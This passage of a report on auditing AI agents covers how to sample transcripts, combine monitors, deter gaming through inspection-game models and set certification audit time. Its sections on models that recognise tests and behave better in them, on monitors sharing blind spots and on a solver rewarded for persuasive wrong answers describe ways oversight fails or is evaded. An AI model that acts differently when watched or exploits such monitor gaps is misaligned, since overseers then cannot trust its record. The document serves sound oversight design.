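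Real faults that are already known can serve the same purpose as planted ones. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity tests in which its models had affected outside parties over the internet, its first search missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found all four known incidents.

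Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search works. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

### Comparing two monitors

Running a second monitor on the same transcripts can reveal some of what the first one missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to catch people who misuse Claude. After each response, software prompts the same model to classify the conversation by whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

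On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger monitor rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the stronger monitor rated high priority. The false alarm rate was 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another monitor, so the true sensitivity could be higher or lower. Some of the 22% that self-assessment did not flag may have been harmless, and both monitors may have missed other harmful conversations. Self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so neither monitor's flags are a complete list of harmful conversations.

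If people check the flags from both monitors, the assessor can use the formula for two incomplete lists to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose people confirm 40 faults flagged by monitor A and 30 flagged by monitor B, including 24 flagged by both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two monitors together found 46, which leaves about four that both missed.

As with the inventory, this estimate is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same faults. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. This seems especially likely when a model assesses its own conversations.

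monika_j and Hobbhahn note that AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and they want outside evaluators to test whether those monitors can be trusted. A useful second monitor should therefore differ from the first in more than its name. It could run on another developer's model, or not be a language model at all. A program that lists every outside address an agent contacted will miss a lot, but probably not the same things as a model that reads the agent's explanations.

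### Deciding which actions an AI auditor examines

AI monitors also cost money, so companies may not run the best one on everything. One response is a trigger rule, a cheap test that selects which of an agent's actions an AI auditor examines closely. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026), software repeatedly revised such rules to improve a score. Catching harmful runs raised the score, while false alarms and the cost of the audits lowered it.

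The auditor caught 81.5% of harmful runs when it examined every action and 72.8% when it followed the revised rules, which used 69% fewer tokens. On a fixed token budget, applying the rules to every run is clearly better than examining every action in some runs and ignoring the others. The tokens needed to cover all runs under the rules would be enough for full audits of only about 30% of them, which would catch about 25% of the harmful runs.

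The false alarm rate varied more, from 6% on one set of runs to 24% on another, and each set had fewer than 70 harmless runs. As with risk scores, the assessor still needs a random sample of the actions that the rules did not flag.

### Adding tests where the logs are thin

No method of choosing logs can reveal a fault that occurs only in situations missing from the logs. This matters most when a new version of an agent will do work that the old version rarely did. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes filling such gaps with a limited number of test runs, called probes, to estimate how well the new version will perform on average before it is deployed.

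Let d be the share of the new version's actions that fall in a given situation, and q the share of the audit data that does. The method chooses probes to minimise

Ψ = sum of d²/q over all situations.

Ψ is 1 when the data match the new version's work exactly, and rises as they diverge. If the new version will meet a situation that the data don't contain, Ψ is infinite, and more logs of the same kind can't help. The paper's upper bound on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ/n, where n is the number of runs in the data.

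Suppose the old version of a customer service agent handled refunds in 1% of its runs, and the new version will handle them in 10%. The assessor has 900 old logs, nine of which involve refunds. Then Ψ = 0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01 = 1.82. Adding 100 ordinary logs leaves Ψ unchanged. If the assessor instead runs 100 refund tests, refunds make up 109 of the 1,000 runs and Ψ falls to 1.00, which lowers the limit on the squared error by 45%.

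Real agents are harder to test because a tester can't always put them directly into the situation of interest. A self-driving car, for example, can reach a difficult junction only by driving there. Li, Bi and Ding therefore allow only probes that could occur given how one situation leads to the next. The tester doesn't know these transitions in advance, so the method works in rounds. In each round, the tester estimates the transitions from the data so far, then chooses and runs some probes.

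The researchers tested the method in two simple simulated worlds and on driving logs from the self-driving car company Waymo. It gave more accurate estimates than using logs alone or choosing probes in other ways. None of the tests involved agents that work with text, which can face far more varied situations than a car in a simulation. The method also assumes that the assessor knows how likely the new version is to take each action in each situation. An assessor of office agents can still use the basic idea by listing the tasks the new version will do, counting how often each appears in the logs, and testing the scarce ones.

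The resulting figure is an average over the agent's work, so it provides little information about rare disasters, even if the probes cover every kind of task.

### What an AI reviewer does when told the error rate

The reviewer who checks a flag may be an AI model, and its instructions can affect how carefully it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short briefs that another AI model had written from US company filings. The filings were newer than the models' training data, and Lijo knew which figures were wrong.

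When told the writer's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. But it tended to check everything or nothing, switching near the rate at which checking became worthwhile under the costs in its instructions. When told the rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

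Lijo's mathematical model of checking explains why a false error rate is so harmful. Let q be the probability that a draft contains a fault, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. A missed fault costs c minutes of work later, and repairing one costs R. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a fault is still undiscovered is e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

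q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ > 1,

so the best time to stop is V = κ × ln(q × (c − R) / κ).

Suppose finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with it later if it is missed takes 600. If 10% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes, and faults will get through in 0.85% of drafts. A reviewer who wrongly believes the rate is 1% will stop after less than a minute and let faults through in 8.5%. This saves 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the total time rises by 33 minutes per draft once someone has dealt with the missed faults. Overestimating the rate tenfold adds only about seven minutes per draft, so it is safer to overestimate the rate than to underestimate it.

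The exact times depend on how quickly the chance of finding a fault falls as checking continues. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because a reviewer who expects fewer faults has less reason to keep looking. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, and Lijo says it provides no direct evidence about people.

The same problem could arise in a log pipeline if the AI filter is told that nearly all flags are false alarms. This may well be true overall but badly wrong for a new type of agent. The assessor can take the stated rate from a recent random sample and update it when the agents change. It may be safer still to tell the filter exactly which checks to make on every transcript. In either case, the assessor should run the planted faults through the filter with its normal instructions.

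### Limits on what people can read

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists saturated human oversight among the ways systems of many agents can fail. Even a small excess of work can saturate reviewers. If they can read 50 transcripts a week and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by ten each week. After a year it is 520, and a new transcript waits more than ten weeks to be read.

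An incident can overload reviewers much faster. Pistillo and colleagues give an example in which one incident produces 5,000 flags. Reviewers reading 50 a week would need almost two years to finish, although they could probably work faster in an emergency. Meanwhile, the agents could continue to cause harm and trigger more flags.

Sampling can shorten the review considerably. If the 5,000 flags look alike, people can read 60 at random in about 30 hours and learn whether most are real. But the assessor still has to deal with the other 4,940, since each may involve separate damage. It is better to decide before any incident what happens when flags exceed a set number. For example, the company could pause the agents involved until people have read a sample.

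Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the delay in three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of a review, and from the start of the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Anthropic says its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. That is often too slow to stop a fault, though the company can still learn from it.

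A heavy load of flags can also lead a company to let AI agents resolve them without human review. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting those cases separately, because otherwise the average delay could fall sharply while people see fewer of the flags.

The assessor should also reserve part of the reviewers' time for reading runs that the monitor didn't flag. In the invented portfolio, suppose reviewers can read 100 agent runs a month and the monitor flags about 40. They could read all the flagged runs, 50 random unflagged ones and ten with planted faults. After six months they would have read 300 random unflagged runs. If all 300 were clean, that would be enough to show that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs are faulty. If the monitor flags 90 runs one month, reviewers should still do the random and planted readings, and read only a random sample of the flagged runs. Otherwise, a monitor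 with many false alarms would take up the time needed for the readings that could show how much it misses.

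## Selecting when the audited party may game the audit

The methods described so far assume that faults are already in place when the assessor chooses what to inspect. But the people who run an AI system may know how the assessor chooses, and some will arrange their work so that the faults are in places the assessor is unlikely to inspect.

An assessor might announce, for example, that reviewers will read every agent run that moves more than $10,000. A team that wants to avoid review can have its agent make three payments of $8,000 in separate runs instead of one of $24,000, and reviewers will read none of them. Monetary unit sampling is harder to evade by splitting payments. With a sampling interval of $2 million, the single payment has a 1.2% chance of selection, and the chance of selecting at least one of the three smaller payments is almost the same. However, a 1.2% chance may not deter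 anyone.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) works through a similar problem for a lender. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, who can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6. Faking an income figure costs 0.3, and faking an asset figure costs 0.2. An applicant who is caught loses the acceptance and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the lender catches 20% of false asset figures, faking one costs 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 on average, the same as the credential. But if the lender never checks income, the applicant fakes that instead, so the lender must also catch 15% of false income figures to raise the average cost of faking one to 0.6.

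Easier compliance also reduces the need for audits. If the credential cost 0.4, the lender would have to catch only 10% of false asset figures and 5% of false income figures. A company that asks its teams for two pages of documentation may therefore need fewer inspections than one that asks for fifty.

### How high the audit rate must be

Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control negotiations of the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). In the basic game, an inspector checks whether another party follows a rule. The inspector can't check everything, and the party decides whether to comply without knowing whether it will be inspected.

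Let g be what the party gains by breaking the rule, L what it loses if an inspection catches it, and d the sensitivity of an inspection. If the audit rate is a, breaking the rule is worth g − a × d × L on average. Complying is at least as good when

a ≥ g / (dL).

| Gain (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Sensitivity (d) | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 40% |
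| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 200%, so no rate is enough |

Halving the sensitivity doubles the number of inspections needed. In the last case, even a party that expects an inspection every time loses only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average and gains 1 from the violation. More inspections of the same kind can't deter it, so the assessor has to find better reviewers, secure heavier penalties or make violations less profitable.

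An assessor who inspects 60 of 600 systems a year has an audit rate of 10%. At a sensitivity of 0.5, this rate deters a violation only if the loss (L) is at least 20 times the gain (g). The loss can include a month-long shutdown and lost customers as well as fines. Assessors will rarely know g or L exactly, and many people follow rules without weighing the gain against the loss, so the formula is better for comparing audit plans than for predicting how many parties will comply.

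False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalize compliant parties. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes them in a model of arms control. If an inspection wrongly accuses a compliant party with probability α, and the accusation carries a penalty F, the required audit rate becomes g / (dL − αF). The AI-assisted auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues tested flagged 51% of flawed transcripts and 31% of sound ones. With g = 1 and L = 10, auditors with these flag rates would need an audit rate of about 20% if false accusations carried no penalty, but 50% if they carried the same penalty as correct ones.

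Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when audits produce false accusations, the best level of auditing is the lowest level that deters gaming. Inspections beyond that level lead to more false accusations without deterring anyone else. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties.

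### Inspectors who can't commit to a rate

An inspector who deters every violation will find none. Inspections cost money, so whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut back, and the audited parties may expect this.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a violation is worth B. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least c/(dB) of the parties break the rule. The inspector stops inspecting when fewer break it, so violations rise, and inspects everyone when more do, so violations fall. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour (a Nash equilibrium) when the audit rate is g/(dL) and the violation rate is c/(dB).

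The penalty L appears only in the audit rate. With g = 1, d = 0.5, c = 1 and B = 20, doubling the penalty has these effects:

| | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, with or without commitment | 20% | 10% |
| Violations if the inspector can't commit | 10% | 10% |
| Violations if the inspector commits | 0% | 0% |

When the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, higher penalties reduce inspections rather than violations. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about police and criminals, and Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same result with two different models. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect" because each side's incentives affect only the other side's behavior.

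Real people may not behave this way. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction in the laboratory and concluded, as their title says, that *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. A person who sees a heavier penalty may become more careful without working out that inspectors will inspect less often. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

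The result also depends on what the inspector gains from catching a violation. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay. Doubling the fine halves both figures, and the share who don't pay falls because each catch is worth more to the operator. A regulator that kept its fines would have the same incentive to keep inspecting, but it would also profit from reporting faults that don't exist.

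Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) argue that heavier penalties also lead offenders to spend more on avoiding detection, and apply the argument to price-fixing companies. If L doubles from 10 to 20 but better concealment halves d from 0.5 to 0.25, the required audit rate stays at 20%.

An inspector who can credibly announce an inspection rate does better. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses a series of periods with a limited number of inspections. The random schedule is the same whether or not the inspector commits to it, but with commitment the other party obeys the rule as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking it. An assessor who has publicly used up the year's 60 inspections by October therefore can't deter anyone in November. It is safer to draw each month's inspections separately, with some chance of inspection in every month.

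To make an announced rate credible, an assessor can write it into a contract or regulation and set the money aside in advance.

### Teams that declare their own systems low risk

The audited party often supplies the information that determines its chance of inspection. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for benefits, loans and taxes, where people may misreport their circumstances. Its "agents" are people or organisations, not AI systems.

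An agency announces an audit rate for each possible report. Each person then reports whatever pays best, given the benefit attached to the report, the audit rate and the penalty for a false report. Where several outcomes are possible, Das and colleagues assume the one that is worst for the agency. Under the best policies they find, the audit rate for a report is

(benefit from the report − benefit the agency leaves to liars) / penalty.

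The rate therefore rises with the benefit, unless the penalty rises just as fast. In one example, an honest low claim is worth 1 to the claimant, a high claim is worth 2, and a false high claim carries a penalty of 4 if the agency audits it. Lying no longer benefits the claimant once the audit rate reaches (2 − 1)/4 = 25%. The policy is worth 0.25 to the agency just below that rate, where everyone makes the high claim, and nearly 1.9 just above it, where everyone is honest. An agency that is unsure of the threshold should therefore aim somewhat above it.

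Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never makes the agency worse off. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the agency in their model commits to its audit rates. It can respond to a doubled penalty by halving the rate, which saves money without changing people's behaviour.

Das and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agency gains no advantage by waiting for the reports before choosing its audit rates, for example by auditing more high claims in a month with suspiciously many of them. People respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, so the agency could have announced the same rates from the start. The proof assumes that the agency knows how common each true type is, that an audit always reveals a false report, that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than benefits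 from one report to the next. Das and colleagues leave small groups and imperfect audits as open problems, and an assessor of 20 agents run by three teams faces both.

The following example extends the paper to AI risk declarations. Suppose a company requires 100 days of compliance work for a high-risk system, 40 for a medium-risk one and 5 for a low-risk one, and each team declares its own system's class. If the assessor discovers a false declaration, the team loses the equivalent of 400 days, mainly because the system has to stop running.

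| Declared risk | Most work a false declaration can save | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 days | 24% |
| Medium | 60 days | 15% |
| High | None | 0% |

If an assessor inspects systems in order of declared risk, a team that honestly declares a high risk gets an inspection, and a team that lies avoids one. The assessor still needs to inspect high-risk systems for faults, but should check declarations mainly among the systems that teams call low risk. If teams declare all 450 tools in the invented portfolio low risk, a rate of 24% means about 107 checks. Checking only the declaration, against access settings and a few logs, might take two hours per tool, so all the checks would take about 27 auditor days. If such checks reveal only half of the false declarations, the assessor needs twice as many checks.

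Das and colleagues find that an agency should sometimes tolerate some lying, because stopping all of it would cost too much. Tolerating lies is riskier with AI systems. In their model, the first people to lie are those who get the least from honesty. Here, those are the teams with high-risk systems, since honesty would mean 100 days of work for them. An assessor who tolerates a little lying would therefore miss the most dangerous systems first.

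The assessor can avoid some checks by basing audit rates on facts that teams can't easily misstate. A tool with no access to personal data, payments or other systems leaves less room for a false declaration, so the assessor can audit it less often than a tool with broad access. The same approach works for providers that exempt their own systems from the EU's high-risk class. For example, the assessor can check exempted recruitment systems more often where there are many logged decisions.

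### An AI auditor that learns to stop auditing

Both parties in an inspection game can be AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver model that answers questions and an auditor model that decides whether to have an answer checked. Training rewards both models, and gives the solver some extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer because ordinary training often favours plausible guesses over admitting uncertainty.

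At the game's only equilibrium, the solver's rewards determine the audit rate, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver behaves well:

audit rate = extra reward for a wrong answer / (reward if not caught − reward if caught)

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the extra reward is 1 and getting caught lowers the solver's reward by 5, the audit rate is 20%. If a catch adds 10 to the auditor's reward, each audit subtracts 1 and a false alarm subtracts a further 2, then 75% of answers are good. Doubling the solver's penalty to 10 halves the audit rate but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises that share to 86%. Tsebelis's result therefore also holds here, where the auditor can't commit because training keeps adjusting it.

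The equilibrium is also generally unstable, so models that learn gradually may not settle into it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a controller change the rewards during training. The solver, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. After each round, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well.

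The share of samples that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or when the researchers trained the solver alone. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the adaptive version gave wrong programs for 57%, and a version with simple fixed rewards did so for 84%. But the adaptive version declined to answer so often that it solved fewer tasks overall. Each version had only one training run. It was also easy to check who was right by running the programs, and an auditor examining a hiring decision rarely has such an easy check.

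Even so, the theory suggests that if a company retrains its AI monitor to reduce false alarms whenever its agents seem to behave well, the monitor may gradually stop checking for faults. Planting faults at a steady rate would give the monitor some to detect even when real ones are rare.

### Audits that suspicion triggers

A customer who pays for answers from a large AI model can't easily tell whether the provider is running a cheaper one. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services in which providers post a deposit. The service reruns a random sample of queries on the promised model, and a provider whose answers don't match loses part of the deposit.

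The designers of such services usually check that the expected penalty for one act of cheating exceeds the saving. Shang and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the provider can cheat repeatedly. Suppose the deposit is 1,000, the provider loses 20% of what remains each time it is caught, and the audit rate is 10%. The expected penalty is 20 at first, but after three detections the deposit is down to 512 and the expected penalty to about 10, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Reputation may work similarly for an AI developer, since a company with three public scandals has less to lose from a fourth.

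Their remedy includes making the audit rate depend on suspicion. Each provider's audit rate is a minimum plus a multiple of a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Software computes the score from unusual patterns in the answers, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers.

| Weight on the suspicion score | Minimum audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% |
| 0.25 | 25.7% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% |
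| 1 | Almost 0% |

In this example, a provider that always cheats has an average score of 0.45. With a weight of 0.5, the score adds 22.5 percentage points to its audit rate, which is still 37%. An honest provider with a score near zero has an audit rate of only 14.5%, and this lower rate for honest providers accounts for the entire saving.

This works only if cheating leaves a signal. Shang and colleagues measured the signal for nine pairs of promised and substitute models. All nine substitutes were detectable, and the signal tended to be stronger when the substitute was much cheaper than the promised model. But if a substitute matched the promised model on every measure, the score would add nothing, and detection would depend entirely on the minimum rate. An assessor should therefore not follow the last row of the table. With a minimum near zero, the assessor would almost never inspect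 a fault that leaves no signal, and would lose the random inspections needed for unbiased estimates.

Das and colleagues' finding that adapting brings no advantage doesn't conflict with this, because their agency adapts to the overall pattern of reports, which no single person can change. A suspicion score, by contrast, responds to each provider's own behaviour, so a provider that cheats more raises its own audit rate. Shang and colleagues prove that their full mechanism, which also changes the penalties and delays deposit withdrawals, deters providers that cheat at a constant rate. They have not proved this for providers that change tactics over time, but none of the changing strategies they simulated evaded it profitably.

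### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that someone weighs a gain against a loss. Companies and the people who run their systems do this, but an AI model in use has no money to lose, and fining its developer doesn't change the model's behaviour until the developer retrains or restricts it. Agarwal and colleagues say that training "incentivizes" a behaviour in a model only in the sense that it makes the behaviour more likely. For a model whose training is finished, g and L may have no meaning.

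Yet a model can behave better in a test than in ordinary use, whether or not anyone intended it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so because the company had installed software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then, as the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015. A large enough penalty might have deterred the company, but it could not have changed the software in cars already sold. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road.

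If an AI model recognises some tests and behaves better in them, the test runs are no longer a fair sample of its work. Suppose a test would reveal a fault half the time, but the model recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those. The sensitivity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the model recognises every test, running more of them is useless. Avenhaus reports a similar problem in Munich, where regular fare dodgers often recognised the ticket inspectors before a check. He gives this as one reason why the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, although the fare-inspection model predicts that they would cover the full cost.

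The best remedy for gaming is to sample from the logs of ordinary work after the work is finished. A model can't respond to a selection that hasn't happened yet. It may have learned that people read some of its logs, but it has no basis for behaving differently in the runs they will read if nothing distinguishes those runs from the rest.

The assessor can also compare how often faults occur in test runs and ordinary runs. Suppose reviewers find no faults in 300 test runs and nine in 300 ordinary runs. If faults were equally common in both, the chance that all nine would fall among the ordinary runs would be (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. The model may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be easier than real work. To tell these apart, the assessor can copy the tasks from the nine faulty runs into the test environment and see whether the faults appear there.

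Some behaviour is too dangerous to wait for in ordinary use, so assessors will still need tests. They can make the tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the same tools, file names and run length as ordinary work. A clean result from an obviously artificial test should count as weaker evidence.

### Keeping control of the selection

The simplest way to game an audit is to choose the sample. A company that offers 100 "representative" transcripts may pick its best ones, or just the ones that are easiest to find. The auditor should therefore select the sample from a complete list and record any item the company fails to produce. If the company can't find five of 60 selected logs, the auditor shouldn't replace them, because the missing logs may be the faulty ones. Counting them as faulty gives an upper limit on the fault rate in the sample.

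A team that learns three weeks ahead which system an auditor will inspect can repair it, add a human reviewer or switch off a risky feature until the auditor leaves. An auditor can select logs without notice, because the events are in the past and the company only has to preserve the records. Inspecting a live system without notice is harder, because the auditor needs access and people to answer questions. One solution is to arrange access for every system at the start of the year and name the selected system on the morning of the inspection.

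A verifiable random draw protects both sides. It takes four steps:

1. The company gives the auditor a numbered list of all the items and publishes a hash of it, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed.
2. The two sides then generate a random seed that neither controls, for example by rolling dice in public, as Colorado does for its election audits.
3. Published software uses the seed to select the items.
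4. Anyone with the list and the seed can repeat the draw.

The order matters because a company that knew the seed before it numbered the list could give the faulty runs numbers that the software wouldn't select. A corrupt auditor who chose the seed alone could try several until the sample left out a friend's systems. A random sample of 60 out of 600 systems leaves out any five particular systems 59% of the time, so such an auditor would need fewer than two tries on average.

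The auditor also has to confirm that the version they test is the one people use. A company can publish a hash of the model file and settings, and the auditor can compare it with records from the servers that handle real requests. An auditor without access to those servers can instead use the signals that Shang and colleagues measured. The auditor can buy the service as an ordinary customer, send it the same questions as the tested version, and compare the answers statistically. A large difference requires an explanation, though a close match doesn't prove that the two versions are identical.

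### Checking the auditors

Auditors respond to incentives too. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires someone to monitor others and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. Suppose 40% of systems break a rule when the auditor inspects 10 out of 100, but only 10% do when the auditor inspects 40. If inspections never miss a violation, the auditor reports four violations on average in both cases. The authority can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't reward the auditor for inspecting 40, and an auditor who dislikes work will inspect 10. In this model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can obtain.

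An authority can avoid this by checking the auditor's work directly instead of counting findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in Gujarat that tested such a system. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

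The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

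AI auditors who depend on a developer for their next contract have much the same conflict of interest as the plants' auditors did. A regulator could collect fees from all developers, assign auditors at random from a qualified list, and have a second team recheck a random tenth of the systems or transcripts. Random assignment may be difficult while few auditors have the skills to examine advanced AI systems, but rechecking needs only a second team. An auditor who expects a recheck one time in ten is also in an inspection game, so the same formula applies. If the second team detects careless work in half the cases where it rechecks such work, the penalty for being caught must be at least 20 times what the auditor saves by being careless.

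## Setting the total effort: staff numbers, capability and autonomy

The previous sections covered how to allocate a fixed amount of auditor time. This section is about how to set that amount. Certifiers of AI management have a written rule for this, which starts with the number of staff.

### How certifiers calculate audit time

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against the standard and certify those that pass. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certification bodies. According to ISO (2025), it is intended to make these audits consistent and credible.

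In ISO's final draft, the annex on audit time bases the calculation on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then applies adjustment factors. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, says it scores the organisation on whether its sector is regulated, how complex its AI systems are, whether their uses are sensitive or high-risk, and how much it depends on third parties. It then converts the scores into percentage changes to the base time. NABCB's checklist quotes the rule that a certifier may divide the calculated time among its auditors but may not reduce the total.

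The certification firm Sensiba reproduces the base times, in auditor days:

| People involved with AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. Contractors and part-time staff count as fractions of a full-time person, and the IT and security teams that support the AI work count too. For a firm with 20 people in the producer role, the audit time starts at seven days. If a high-risk use added 20% and a complex system 10%, the audit would take 9.1 days. The certifier then returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit in the third year.

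Base time rises much more slowly than staff numbers, so auditors have four hours per person when there are ten producers but about 36 minutes per person when there are 175.

### Why certifiers count staff

A common rule limits how far certifiers can compete for customers by offering shorter, cheaper audits. The IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, says its older rules for quality and environmental audits aim for consistency, both between certifiers and between similar clients of one certifier (IAF, 2015). Staff numbers suit this aim because a certifier can check them against payroll records, and they mean roughly the same thing in a bank and a hospital.

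Headcount is also a reasonable basis for setting audit time, given what these audits examine. According to NABCB's checklist, the objectives are to determine whether the management system works, whether the client has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has met its own goals. Auditors pursue these largely by interviewing people and reading procedures, and a larger staff means more people to interview and more handovers between them. The audit doesn't set out to measure how often an AI system is wrong, so it is unfair to criticize five days as too short for that, and it is a mistake to read the certificate as evidence about the systems.

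But headcount is a less reliable basis for audit time than it seems, because certifiers may not count everyone. *Question 37.11 Audit time determination*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, discusses a client with 240 staff whose certifier had based the audit time on only 98. The certifier's reason was that 140 factory workers did repetitive work. Excluding all 140 would still leave 100 people, so the certifier's template must have included other reductions. In another answer, European Accreditation says that an audit can't realistically remain as effective if reductions add up to much more than 30%.

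### Ten people with thousands of agents

A firm with ten people running 5,000 AI agents built by others would get 3.5 audit days under the table's figures, or about 20 seconds per agent. A firm with 150 people running four simple AI tools, also built by others, would get nine days, or about 18 hours per tool. Even if the adjustments added 30% to the first audit and took 30% off the second, the second would still be longer, at 6.3 days compared with about 4.6.

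The first firm is plausible. Goldman (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told a conference in June that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days he manages tens of thousands.

The rule can also shorten an audit as AI takes over more of the work. If a producer with 150 people replaces 100 of them with agents, its base audit time falls from 13 days to 10.

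One possible fix is to count agents as staff. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. At that ratio, a firm of 20 producers would count as 134 people, and its base time would rise from seven days to 13.

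However, these counts are poor measures of how much there is to audit. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI calculates a similar figure, 3.1 agent workdays, by adding up the hours that agents run, including agents started by other agents, and dividing by eight. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure. Counts of agents can also include many that are idle. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people, so a count of open sessions could be five times the number working. They expect any ratio of AI to people to become inflated and unrepresentative.

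Many agents may also be copies that do identical work, and the tenth copy needs less attention than the first. European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* explains that when many staff do the same job, an information security certifier may count only the square root of their number, depending on the risk of the work. If the same rule covered agents, the first firm's 5,000 identical agents would count as 71 people. Adding the ten staff makes 81, which would raise the base time from 3.5 days to 7.5.

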